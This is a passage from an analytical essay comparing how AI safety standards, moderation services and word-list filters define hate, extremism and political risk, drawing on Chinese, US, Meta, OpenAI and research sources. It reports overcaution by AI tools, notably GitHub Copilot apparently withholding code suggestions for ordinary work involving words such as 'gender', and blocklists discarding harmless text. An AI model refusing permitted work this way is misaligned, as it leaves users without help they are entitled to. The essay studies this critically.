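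At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Providers also may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of its content contains any of the risks in the first four groups. An appendix of reference methods describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, which providers should update every week. It should have at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so providers have a good deal of freedom over the rest.

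The standard also forbids providers from refusing every political question. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" information, and it must answer all others. For testing, providers need at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, and these must cover China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. Providers must also bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception".

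Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, along with other technology companies, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This doesn't show that the standard shaped Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's definition of political content is much narrower than the standard's first group of risks, and is closest to one item in that group, "false and harmful information".

The main objection to the Chinese list is that several entries don't require the content to be false. An accurate report about contaminated baby milk could harm the national image, and a peaceful argument for independence could count as separatism. People who consider criticism of the state a basic right will see these entries as censorship presented as safety. A defender can reply that every state forbids some speech to protect itself, that ordinary people suffer most when public order breaks down, and that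 companies are better off with a written list than with orders they can't predict. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets conditions on political content in the language models that US federal agencies buy. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order's stated concern is that diversity, equity and inclusion principles lead to "the suppression or distortion of factual information".

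Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the follow-up guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

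On one reading, that last exception would let a company keep a disputed rule about hate speech in its filter as long as it showed the rule to users, so the principle would mainly affect judgments that a company hides.

The guidance doesn't list forbidden content. Every vendor must hand over its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model and some instructions for users, and give users a way to complain. An agency that wants more can ask which kinds of output the vendor's safety filters restrict, how the model did on political bias tests, and whether the vendor changed anything to comply with a foreign government's rules. A company that had adjusted a model to meet the Chinese standard would have to disclose it if an agency asked. Agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency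 Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. The guidance also exempts national security systems and models under free, open-source licences.

Critics have attacked both the idea and its enforcement. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and the bias tests they may ask about are the vendor's own.

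The deeper objection is that "ideological dogma" is as contested as "demeaning". Suppose a developer adjusts an image generator so that its pictures of doctors include more women. Someone who supports the change may say that the developer corrected a distortion, because the training pictures under-represented women. Someone who supports the order may say that the developer replaced what the data showed with what it wished were true. Both appeal to accuracy, so a principle of truth-seeking can't settle the dispute until someone says whether the pictures should match the doctors in the training data, the doctors in one country today, or doctors in general.

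Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and by May the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance to its own contracts. The guidance lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise. It does not limit what a company's filter may block for ordinary customers.

### Who counts as a terrorist

Three of the lists mention terrorism or extremism, but none defines who counts as a terrorist or an extremist. AILuminate gives terrorism as an example of unlawful violence, Qwen3Guard includes extremism among unethical acts, and the Chinese standard forbids promoting either. People who agree on every fact about an armed group may still disagree about whether its members are terrorists, for example when the group defended one person's village and killed another's brother.

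A company can avoid writing its own definition by borrowing an official list. Meta does this for Facebook and Instagram. It keeps a list of "dangerous" organisations and people, which isn't public, and restricts what users may say about them. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024), Meta's list is at least as extensive as the American government lists on which it is partly based. Those cover foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and major drug traffickers. (The Oversight Board is a body that Meta funds through a trust. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company and its policy recommendations don't.)

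Borrowing from the American lists gives moderators in dozens of countries the same answer, and anyone can look those lists up. But the borrowed part of Meta's list reflects one government's judgment about which armed groups are terrorists, and Meta applies that judgment in countries whose governments and citizens may see those groups differently.

The Arabic word "shaheed" shows what can happen when a filter combines such a list with a rule about praise. It is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for soldiers who die in war, for victims of accidents or natural disasters, and as a given name. Meta generally allowed the word, but when a post applied it to someone on the list, Meta presumed it was praise and removed the post, even if it was a news report. The user also received a severe "strike" and could lose their account after several. Meta believed that "shaheed" probably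 led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

Meta had doubts about the rule and began reviewing it in 2020, but couldn't agree on a replacement. It asked the Board for advice in February 2023. The Board had nearly finished when Hamas attacked Israel that October, and it delayed its opinion until March 2024 to check whether its recommendations would hold up during the war that followed. The Board accepted that extremists use the word to glorify killers, but found the ban disproportionate because it removed a lot of reporting and neutral comment and mostly affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word.

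The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, the Board said, Meta should still allow news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and calls for violence against people. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024) explains that the company then tested the shorter list on real posts. Meta concluded that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, and in July 2024 it committed to the change in full.

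Under the new rule, a post that announces the funeral of "the shaheed" and names a dead commander can stay up. If the post shows him with a rifle, a moderator has to decide whether it is news.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the blanket ban as effectively over. Its data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 and found that the number of daily posts containing the word with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) repeats this figure as evidence of the change's impact. This evidence is weak because the two periods covered different months of a war in which people had many deaths to write about, and the team reported no comparison with similar words that Meta had never restricted. The figure also includes every use of the word, so it can't show how many of the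 extra posts were journalism and how many praised killers.

The change drew criticism from both sides. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, presents the Board's opinion as loosening the rules against glorifying violence. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, welcomed the opinion but called Meta's response inadequate, partly because the company still refuses to publish its list of people and organisations or its list of banned terms.

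Meta changed less about the list itself. It agreed to explain how it adds and removes names and to audit the existing ones. It refused to publish even the total number of entries, saying people might misinterpret the figures without the full list, and it declined to report its filters' accuracy by language. To come off the list, a group must have given up violence and hate and must not serve as a symbol of either. It must also be absent from the three US government lists, so a militia that disarms and enters parliament stays on Meta's list as long as the US government keeps it on any of those three.

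## Which ethnic, religious and political groups the rules protect

Meta's list of dangerous organisations names groups that users may not praise. A list of protected characteristics instead shields people from attack, so the same hostile sentence can break a rule when it's about one group and pass when it's about another.

Facebook's list of protected traits was longer from the start than the one in international law. *Scope Creep* (The Future of Free Speech, 2023) compares it with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that prohibits national, racial or religious hatred when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Facebook's first public rule listed nine traits and forbade even "singling out" people because of them. A year later the company narrowed the ban to "attacks".

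### Definitions of hate

OpenAI's hate category covers anything that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" because of race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Hostility towards anyone else falls under harassment, which applies to "any target".

Under AILuminate, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, a chatbot may demean people for anything except their "sensitive personal characteristics". Its examples of permitted grounds are "profession, political affiliation or criminal history", but the definition gives no examples of sensitive characteristics. An insult to communists is therefore not a hazard under AILuminate unless it also encourages a crime, whereas OpenAI's scheme moves it to a different category.

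Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists ten protected traits, including caste and religious affiliation but not political opinion. It protects age only when a post mentions age together with a listed trait, and it gives occupation some protection on the same condition. It protects migrants and refugees only from the most severe attacks.

### One sentence about four groups

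The verdicts below apply the written rules to the sentence "All X should be driven out of this town", where X is Catholics, Dalits (the people at the bottom of South Asia's caste hierarchy), communists or landlords. No filter was run, and a trained model could classify the sentences differently.

| X | OpenAI | AILuminate | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Hate | Hate, if the sentence demeans them | Forbidden call for exclusion |
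| Dalits | Hate | Hate, if it demeans them and caste counts as "sensitive" | Forbidden call for exclusion |
| Communists | Harassment | Not hate | Not hateful conduct |
| Landlords | Harassment | Not hate | Not hateful conduct |

The effect of OpenAI's categories depends heavily on how an operator uses them. A website that blocks everything the service flags would treat all four groups alike, but one that blocks only what is flagged as hate would let users call for the expulsion of communists and landlords.

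AILuminate's verdicts depend on how literally an annotator reads "driven out". Its crime categories forbid encouraging violence or intimidation against anyone, and annotators need to decide only whether a response breaks any rule, not which one. An annotator who takes the phrase to mean mob violence would fail all four versions, whatever the list of traits includes, while one who takes it to mean a rent strike might pass the version about landlords. Meta has a separate policy on threats and incitement, which could apply to any of the four.

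Migrants would be a harder case for Meta. Meta puts calls for exclusion in the less severe of its two tiers of attack, where migrants have no protection, so the example sentence about them doesn't break the hate rule. Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, reported from internal documents that Facebook already protected migrants against calls for violence but not against calls for exclusion. Moderators had to allow posts that called migrants "filthy" and remove posts that called them "filth". Meta limits the protection so that people can discuss immigration policy, and someone who wants fewer migrants in the country can hardly argue for that without proposing to exclude people. A critic can answer that the example sentence is about driving out neighbours and proposes no policy.

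### Religion and politics

All three schemes treat insults to someone's party differently from insults to someone's religion. Meta, for example, would remove "People of 'X religion' are stupid" but allow "Supporters of 'X political movement' are stupid", according to its *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to 'Zionist'* (2024).

The case for protecting political groups less than religious ones is that democratic politics consists largely of attacking other people's positions, often rudely. Parties seek power over everyone, and a ruling party could use protection from insult against its critics. People can also leave a party more easily than a religion, which is often tied to their family and community.

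The case against protecting religious groups but not political ones is that people also convert or lose their faith, and churches also try to change the law. Political opinions can be as dangerous to hold as religious beliefs. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people as alleged communists. A defender of the distinction can reply that rules against threats already cover calls for killing, whoever the victims are. But those rules don't cover a campaign to get every communist in town sacked, whereas Meta's ban on economic exclusion would cover the same campaign against Catholics.

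### Caste as a separate trait

The eight traits that Angwin and Grassegger listed in 2017 didn't include caste. OpenAI and Meta now both name it. If caste had no entry of its own, a moderator would have to fit it under religion, race or ethnicity. Religion fits badly because many Dalits are Christians, Muslims or Buddhists, and a moderator in Dublin or Manila may not recognise a caste insult as ethnic. People who oppose a separate entry argue that words like "ancestry" would cover the same attacks, and that naming caste casts suspicion on Hindus, while "race" and "religion" don't single anyone out. Supporters reply that a trait is easy to overlook when the list doesn't name it.

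The entry also protects people at the top of the caste hierarchy. The worked example would get the same verdicts if X were Brahmins instead of Dalits. Some people consider this fair, while others think it reflects a misunderstanding of caste.

Meta goes further and bans specific stereotypes, including "references to Dalits as menial laborers". Suppose a campaigner writes that most of the people who clean a city's sewers by hand are Dalits, and that the city should be ashamed of it. Meta defines stereotypes as dehumanising comparisons, so her post should pass, but a filter that has learned to associate Dalits with dirty jobs could easily flag it. The exception for quoting hateful speech to condemn it wouldn't clearly help her, because she isn't quoting anyone.

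### Jews, Israelis and "Zionists"

Some Jews are atheists and some are converts with no Jewish ancestors, so neither religion nor ethnicity alone describes all Jews. If a list protects both traits, as OpenAI's and Meta's do, the filter's makers don't have to choose between them. They still have to decide which group is meant when a word might refer to Jews, to Israelis or to people with a political opinion.

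"Zionist" can mean a supporter of a political movement, or it can stand in for "Jew" or "Israeli." Zionism is the movement for a Jewish homeland in what is now Israel, and Meta doesn't protect supporters of political movements. Its older guidance treated "Zionist" as a proxy for Jews or Israelis only when a post compared Zionists to rats or when the context made the meaning plain, such as a post that mentioned Jews celebrating Passover and went on "I hate those Zionists."

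In July 2024, after consulting 145 academics and civil society representatives, Meta extended the rule to posts that claim Zionists run the world or control the media, compare them to pigs, filth or vermin, call for physical harm to them, deny their existence or mock them for having a disease, unless the post is explicitly about the political movement. Meta found nothing close to a global consensus on what "Zionist" means. Many of the people it consulted considered the word a stand-in for Jews or Israelis, especially when it appears alongside old conspiracy theories about Jewish power. Many others said it refers to followers of an ideology, and nowadays mostly to the Israeli government and its supporters.

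While Meta was still reviewing the rule, Amnesty International warned in *Zionism/Zionist hate speech policy review must not stifle legitimate criticism* that a "blanket ban" on criticising Zionists would silence Palestinians, Jews and others speaking about atrocities in Gaza. Meta adopted a much narrower rule. A post that says "Zionists support an unjust war" can stay up. But "Zionists control how the papers cover this war" could be a complaint about lobbying or a version of the conspiracy theory, and under the rule it will probably be read as the latter. Meta concedes that its moderators and software often have little context.

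People who take "Zionist" to mean Jews can object that the rule covers too little. The rules forbid "No Jews allowed!" on a café's page as a call for exclusion, but the new list doesn't mention exclusion, so "No Zionists allowed!" may be acceptable. The two notices have much the same effect for someone who regards a bond with Israel as part of being Jewish, while someone who regards Zionism as a political programme would see the second as similar to turning away supporters of a party.

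Part of the 2024 rule may be out of date. When Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct", it deleted the general ban on statements that a protected group doesn't or shouldn't exist. It's unclear whether denying the existence of "Zionists" still breaks the rules.

### Nationalities and governments

Meta left open how to treat the statement "Zionists are war criminals". Its hate policy forbade comparing any protected group to criminals, but people often say "the Americans" when they mean the American government or army. Meta sent three cases about nationalities to the Oversight Board, which decided them in *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024).

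The Board restored an Arabic post that called both Russians and Americans criminals but said the Americans were "more honorable" for admitting it. The Board reasoned that the post was most likely comparing two states. It upheld the removal of a comment that said "all Indians are rapists" and of a reply that said "genocide" and added that "all Israelis are criminals". A minority disagreed, arguing that Meta could have reduced the harm without removing the comments.

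The Board recommended an exception for posts that name people who act for a state, such as soldiers or officials, or crimes typical of states, such as atrocities. It also suggested that words like "all" may show that the speaker means a whole people. These signals can conflict, as they did in the reply about Israelis, which used both "genocide", a crime typical of states, and "all". The majority saw no sign that the writer was criticising what the Israeli state had done, even though the thread was about the war in Gaza. Meta's current rule doesn't include the recommended exception, although it now treats an accusation of ordinary criminality as a less severe insult.

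### Facebook's subset rule

A list of protected traits doesn't show how the rules apply to a post that names two traits at once. Facebook's answer became notorious in 2017, when Angwin and Grassegger published a slide used to train its moderators. The slide listed female drivers, black children and white men, and identified white men as the group the rules protected.

Facebook protected a group if all the traits that defined it were on its list of protected traits. White men qualified because race and sex were both on the list, but black children and female drivers were "subsets" that users could attack more freely, because age and driving weren't. By the same reasoning, Facebook left up a congressman's call to hunt down and kill "radicalized" Muslims. It removed a post by the poet Didi Delgado that began "All white people are racist" and disabled her account for seven days.

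The slide mixes up two separate choices: how to treat race and whether to protect age. Facebook's logic protected black men as much as white men, and white children as little as black children. The contrast that angered people arose because the list left out age, and adding it would fix the problem without treating races differently. Facebook soon added age, according to ProPublica's follow-up later that year, *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules Allows Vile Posts*, but attacks on poor children or Indian taxi drivers were still acceptable. Meta's present rule gives the taxi drivers some protection because it covers occupation when an attack mentions it together with nationality.

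A subset rule has some merit, because people need to be able to write harshly about Catholic bishops or Saudi judges. A rule that treats every such phrase as an attack on a religion or a nation would protect the powerful. But under a subset rule, anyone who wants to attack a protected group can get around the protection by adding an adjective to the group's name.

### Equal or weighted protection

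Filter designers must also decide whether every race, sex or religion should have the same protection. A symmetric rule treats "white people are stupid" and "Black people are stupid" alike. A weighted rule gives more protection to groups that have suffered more discrimination.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Angwin and Grassegger that colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that a global company needs consistent standards because people around the world disagree about what is acceptable.

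According to slides for a policy meeting, published by Facebook (2018), users considered "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", although the rules forbade both. For *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed women whose posts Facebook had removed, and described moderation as often unclear, subjective and discriminatory. Nurik recruited the women from a movement protesting against such removals, so the interviews can't show how common their experience was.

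By 2019 Facebook's researchers had surveyed more than 10,000 users about 75 hateful posts. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that almost all of the ten posts users considered worst were about minorities, and that white conservatives the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed. Yet according to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of hate speech takedowns over an unstated period concerned contempt, inferiority or disgust towards white people and men.

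The researchers proposed that software automatically delete hate speech only against Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report other hate speech. Executives rejected the plan in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer delete attacks on women or Mexicans. A document prepared for one of them also warned that "conservative partners" might object.

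Facebook then changed how it enforced the rule but not the rule itself. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported that contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans still counted as hate speech, but that the software no longer deleted them automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The published policy still treated all these groups alike, so its readers could not have known that the software protected some groups more than others.

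Reddit, the discussion site, took the opposite approach and wrote the weighting into its rule. The first version withheld protection from "groups of people who are in the majority", as reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Reddit bans “hate speech” but only against certain groups* (2020). Reddit removed the phrase within days and said it did so "after digesting feedback", as quoted in Gigafact's *Did Reddit revise its hate speech policies* (2020). The new text denied protection to people who promote hateful attacks or hide their hate behind "bad faith claims of discrimination".

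Whatever one thinks of its aim, Reddit's first wording, which excluded majorities from protection, was hard to apply because a group can be a majority in one country and a minority in another. Hindus are the majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan, and Reddit has users in both. A majority can also lack power, as Black South Africans did throughout apartheid.

The best argument for symmetric rules is that a person whom strangers call vermin because of her race is wronged however well or badly her group is doing on average. Symmetric rules also mean that the company, which has no democratic mandate, does not have to rank groups by disadvantage in every country and revise the ranking whenever power changes hands.

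Supporters of weighting argue that insults should be judged by their effects. They point out that "gay people are disgusting" targets people whom some governments still imprison, while "men are pigs" rarely has consequences. They add that a rule that treats all groups alike can silence the people it should help, because it's hard to describe racism without criticising white people. Black users told Dwoskin and colleagues that they had started writing "wipipo" instead of "white people" to avoid having posts removed.

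The two sides disagree about what makes hate speech wrong. If the wrong is judging people by their race, every race has the same claim to protection, but if it is helping to keep a group down, only some groups can suffer it. Better evidence won't settle that disagreement, but it could settle part of the dispute about Facebook. The 90% figure resulted partly from the symmetric rule and partly from how Facebook's software enforced it. The software was good at finding common phrases such as "men are pigs", but Facebook had decided not to let it delete many slurs automatically because it couldn't tell insults from friendly use within a group. A better classifier applying the same rule would have removed more attacks on minorities.

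### How seven systems scored 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison of how filters treat different groups. The researchers built more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into templates such as "All [group] are a plague on society", some with an added call to act. They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose language models that have since been superseded. They converted each system's scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

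| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The seventh system, Mistral Large, scored the sentences about "woke people" at 0.739. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.526 for "woke people" and 0.382 for Christians.

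All six systems in the table gave higher scores to the sentences about Christians than to those about "woke people", but the gap was large only for OpenAI's service. This is consistent with its written definition, which lists religion but not political outlook. Mistral's service scored the two groups almost the same. Some of the disagreement between the systems may therefore come from different rules about who is protected, and a low score for "woke people" isn't necessarily an error.

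Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender and race, with standard deviations of 0.194, 0.223 and 0.231. They varied most for education and interest groups (both 0.311) and for class (0.296). Fasching and Lelkes take this as a sign that the systems recognise hatred of traditionally protected groups more readily. The use of slurs to name some groups probably contributed too, because a slur makes a hateful sentence easier to recognise. Going by their list of groups and the size of each category, slurs make up 15 of the 20 entries for race, six of the nine for gender and five of the eight for sexual orientation, while class and education consist mostly of neutral terms such as "poor people" and "graduate students". But slurs can't be the whole explanation, because religion has only one among its 13 entries and its scores varied only slightly more than those for race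 (0.246). By the same count, Jews are listed under religion rather than race.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the four general-purpose models a short instruction that didn't define hate speech. They had first tried ten instructions, some with definitions, on 1,000 sentences, and each model's verdicts hardly changed. An operator who pastes a list of protected traits into a prompt may therefore get less change than expected. However, the researchers don't report whether any of their definitions protected different groups, and a proper test would need definitions that did.

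In tests with friendly sentences, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 or less. A rule that protects the targets of hate doesn't cover compliments to a hateful group, so a filter that blocks such compliments is applying something closer to Meta's ban on praising dangerous organisations.

The study can't show which system is right because it didn't compare the scores with people's judgments. The researchers are now making that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. All the sentences were in English, and the choice of groups reflects American politics. The list includes Catholics, communists and "RINOs" (an insult for Republicans whom other Republicans consider disloyal), but not Dalits or landlords.

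## Word lists

A word list contains only terms, with no definition of hate or list of protected groups. Many filters still use word lists, such as the keyword library described in China's safety standard. Each entry reflects someone's decision that a word is risky enough to block wherever it appears.

### How matching works

A filter usually first normalises the text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and accents. It then splits the text into words and looks each one up in its list. If it finds a match, such as "cripples" in a museum's caption about a disability rights march, it blocks the text.

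Some filters match a string of letters anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. This catches plurals and compounds missing from the list, but it also catches harmless words. For example, a filter that searches for "sex" blocks "Essex" and "sextets".

Word lists ignore how a word is used. A stranger who shouts "cripple" at a wheelchair user is insulting them. A museum may quote the word to record what onlookers said, a dictionary may define it, and a disabled comedian may apply it to herself with pride. Filtering by word list produces the same result for all four texts because they contain the same string.

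Language models also confuse use with mention, though less completely. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) tested several systems on replies that repeat a hateful claim to rebut it. GPT-4, since superseded, labelled about 9% of these replies as hate speech, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%. Prompts that explained the difference between use and mention reduced the language models' errors. A word list can't be corrected this way and flags every rebuttal that repeats a listed term.

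Blocking a word does much more damage when the word names a subject than when it is a slur that people rarely use except to insult. Someone who wants schools to teach about gender identity and someone who wants them to stop both need the word "gender" to say so. A list that includes the word blocks both, and so treats the whole subject as suspect.

### GitHub Copilot

The programming assistant GitHub Copilot suggests code as a developer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a coded list of 1,170 words, and he decoded much of the list. According to NYU's *Banned*, GitHub had stored each word as a hash, the code produced by passing the word through a mathematical function. A hash doesn't reveal its word, but anyone who knows the function can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list.

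Copilot's word list covered offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot checked both the developer's input and its own suggestions against it. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to save the company embarrassment, not to protect users from offensive text. Listing both Israel and Palestine favours neither side of the conflict, but a developer writing a menu of countries may get no help with either.

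In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a bug report on GitHub's forum, a user complained that suggestions stopped in code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The user called this a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". A fashion industry worker replied that age and gender were basic to their data and entirely apolitical, and called the idea of banned words an American bias.

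Another developer described a small experiment in the undated blog post *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*. The developer made a table of facts about five Canadian cities and asked Copilot for a series of nearly identical functions, each to look up one fact. Copilot wrote the functions for population, age, income and university education, but stalled on the percentages of immigrants and transgender people. To test whether those two topics were simply rarer in the code Copilot had learned from, the developer tried the percentage of data scientists, which the Canadian census doesn't cover. Copilot wrote that function at once. This makes rarity a less likely explanation, but the developer could only infer that a safety filter was responsible.

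GitHub describes its filtering in general terms. Salva, writing as a GitHub vice-president in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, says the company checks prompts and responses for "toxic language", such as hate speech, sexual content, violence and evidence of self-harm, and cuts short or discards any response that fails. A "gender" column in a customer table fits none of these categories. GitHub's *Application card* for code suggestions defines content filtering as a system that detects and blocks harmful, offensive or insecure content. GitHub's troubleshooting guide explains that suggestions may be missing from a file because an administrator has excluded it. The guide doesn't mention blocked words, so a developer whose suggestions vanish at "gender" won't find the reason there.

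It's unclear whether Copilot still behaves this way. A later commenter on the bug report said it did. Elsewhere, some users found that code completion failed on gender but Copilot's chat feature handled it, and others had no trouble. These reports are old or undated, and GitHub's descriptions are too general to settle the question.

### The C4 training data

Lists can also determine which text a model learns from. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train language models. They discarded every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

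*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but about 21% of the text, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept. One likely reason is that a single listed word was enough to remove a whole document, and longer documents have more chances to contain one.

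The researchers grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents by subject. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations, including heterosexuality, were more likely to be discarded than those that mentioned races or ethnic groups. When the researchers read a sample of discarded documents, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Some of these discussed same-sex marriage. A defender of the list can point out that most of the sample did contain what the list was meant to remove.

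The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Slurs that Black speakers also use among themselves may account for part of the difference. The dialect labels are uncertain because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets, which are written differently from web pages. But the gap is very large, and Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training data from the web.

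### Google's advertising blocks

In 2020, advertisers could type a phrase into Google Ads to find YouTube videos to advertise on, but Google blocked some phrases. For *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021), journalists at The Markup asked four advocacy groups for terms related to racial justice, narrowed the suggestions to 62 and tried each one. Google fully or partly blocked 20 of them (32%).

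Google blocked "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but not "White lives matter", "all lives matter" or "White power". It also blocked "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion". The journalists worked out that Google blocked "Black power" as an exact phrase, "Muslim" wherever it appeared as a word, and "sex" wherever those three letters appeared together.

Google had a reason to be wary of such terms. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) cites Google's policy against letting advertisers target people by "identity and belief", which the company feared could stigmatise them. Advertisers could, for example, use ads aimed at Muslim audiences to insult them. The policy doesn't explain why Google allowed "Christian fashion", or why it allowed more than two-thirds of the hate phrases in an earlier test by The Markup. Input's *YouTube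 will no longer let ads target terms like white power* reports that, according to Google, other checks stopped ads from ever running on those phrases.

The list also hid videos regardless of the opinions they expressed. Blocking "Black Lives Matter" hid a fundraising video by a fitness instructor and could also hide a video in which PragerU, a conservative group, argues that the movement doesn't help Black people. The study's 62 terms came from groups on one side of American politics, so it can't show how Google treated ordinary conservative phrases such as "pro-life".

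After The Markup contacted Google, the company blocked "White power" and the other phrases that the journalists had contrasted with the racial justice terms. It also blocked 32 more of the 62 racial justice terms, including "Black excellence", which brought the blocked share to 84%. Blocking more subjects made the treatment of the two sides more equal. Google also made the response to newly blocked terms look the same as the response to a term with no relevant videos, so outsiders could no longer tell which words were on the list.

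### The Enola Gay

In February 2025 the Pentagon ordered the US armed forces to remove online content that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. The Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images marked for removal. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reported that some seemed to have been flagged only because their files contained the word "gay". One showed the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Others showed service members surnamed Gay, or a dredging project in California where a local engineer had that surname. A photograph of army biologists was flagged apparently because its caption described them recording the gender of fish.

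Louisville Public Media's *Pentagon restores webpages of Black veterans, Navajo Code Talkers and others* (2025) reports that an unnamed official later confirmed the review had used "gender" and "gay" as search terms and called the review too hasty in some respects. The time pressure was severe, and the Marine Corps had one civilian employee available for the work, who had identified at least 10,000 images.

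Supporters of the order believe diversity programmes divide soldiers by race and sex, and the Pentagon said it corrected removals outside the order's scope. Opponents consider the order an attempt to erase women and minorities from military history. Neither side wanted to remove the Enola Gay, a bomber named after its pilot's mother, so it was a false positive by either side's standard. The two sides do disagree about whether a page celebrating the first women to pass Marine infantry training promotes diversity, and a keyword search can't settle that.

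The cases also show that listing a word doesn't require any particular politics. Copilot users reported that it stopped at the word "gender", apparently to avoid offence, and the Pentagon searched for the same word to find diversity material.

### HurtLex

HurtLex is a list whose makers published its categories. Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, built it from more than 1,000 Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. De Mauro sorted them into 17 categories, which include:

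| Category | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| General derogatory words | 26.7% |
| Animals | 9.9% |
| Professions and occupations | 7.5% |
| Cognitive disabilities | 6.0% |
| Prostitution | 5.0% |
| Ethnic slurs | 3.9% |
| Homosexuality | 2.8% |
| Physical disabilities | 2.1% |
| Social and economic disadvantage | 1.5% |

The table shows which subjects the list associates with insult. Jobs have nearly twice as many entries as ethnic slurs. A reader might object that it's demeaning to list disability, poverty and homosexuality beside categories for moral defects and the seven deadly sins. De Mauro would reply that he was recording how Italians insult each other, which includes calling people poor, disabled or gay. He deliberately included neutral words that become insults only in some contexts. That is sensible in a study of insults, but a filter that blocks every entry ignores the context.

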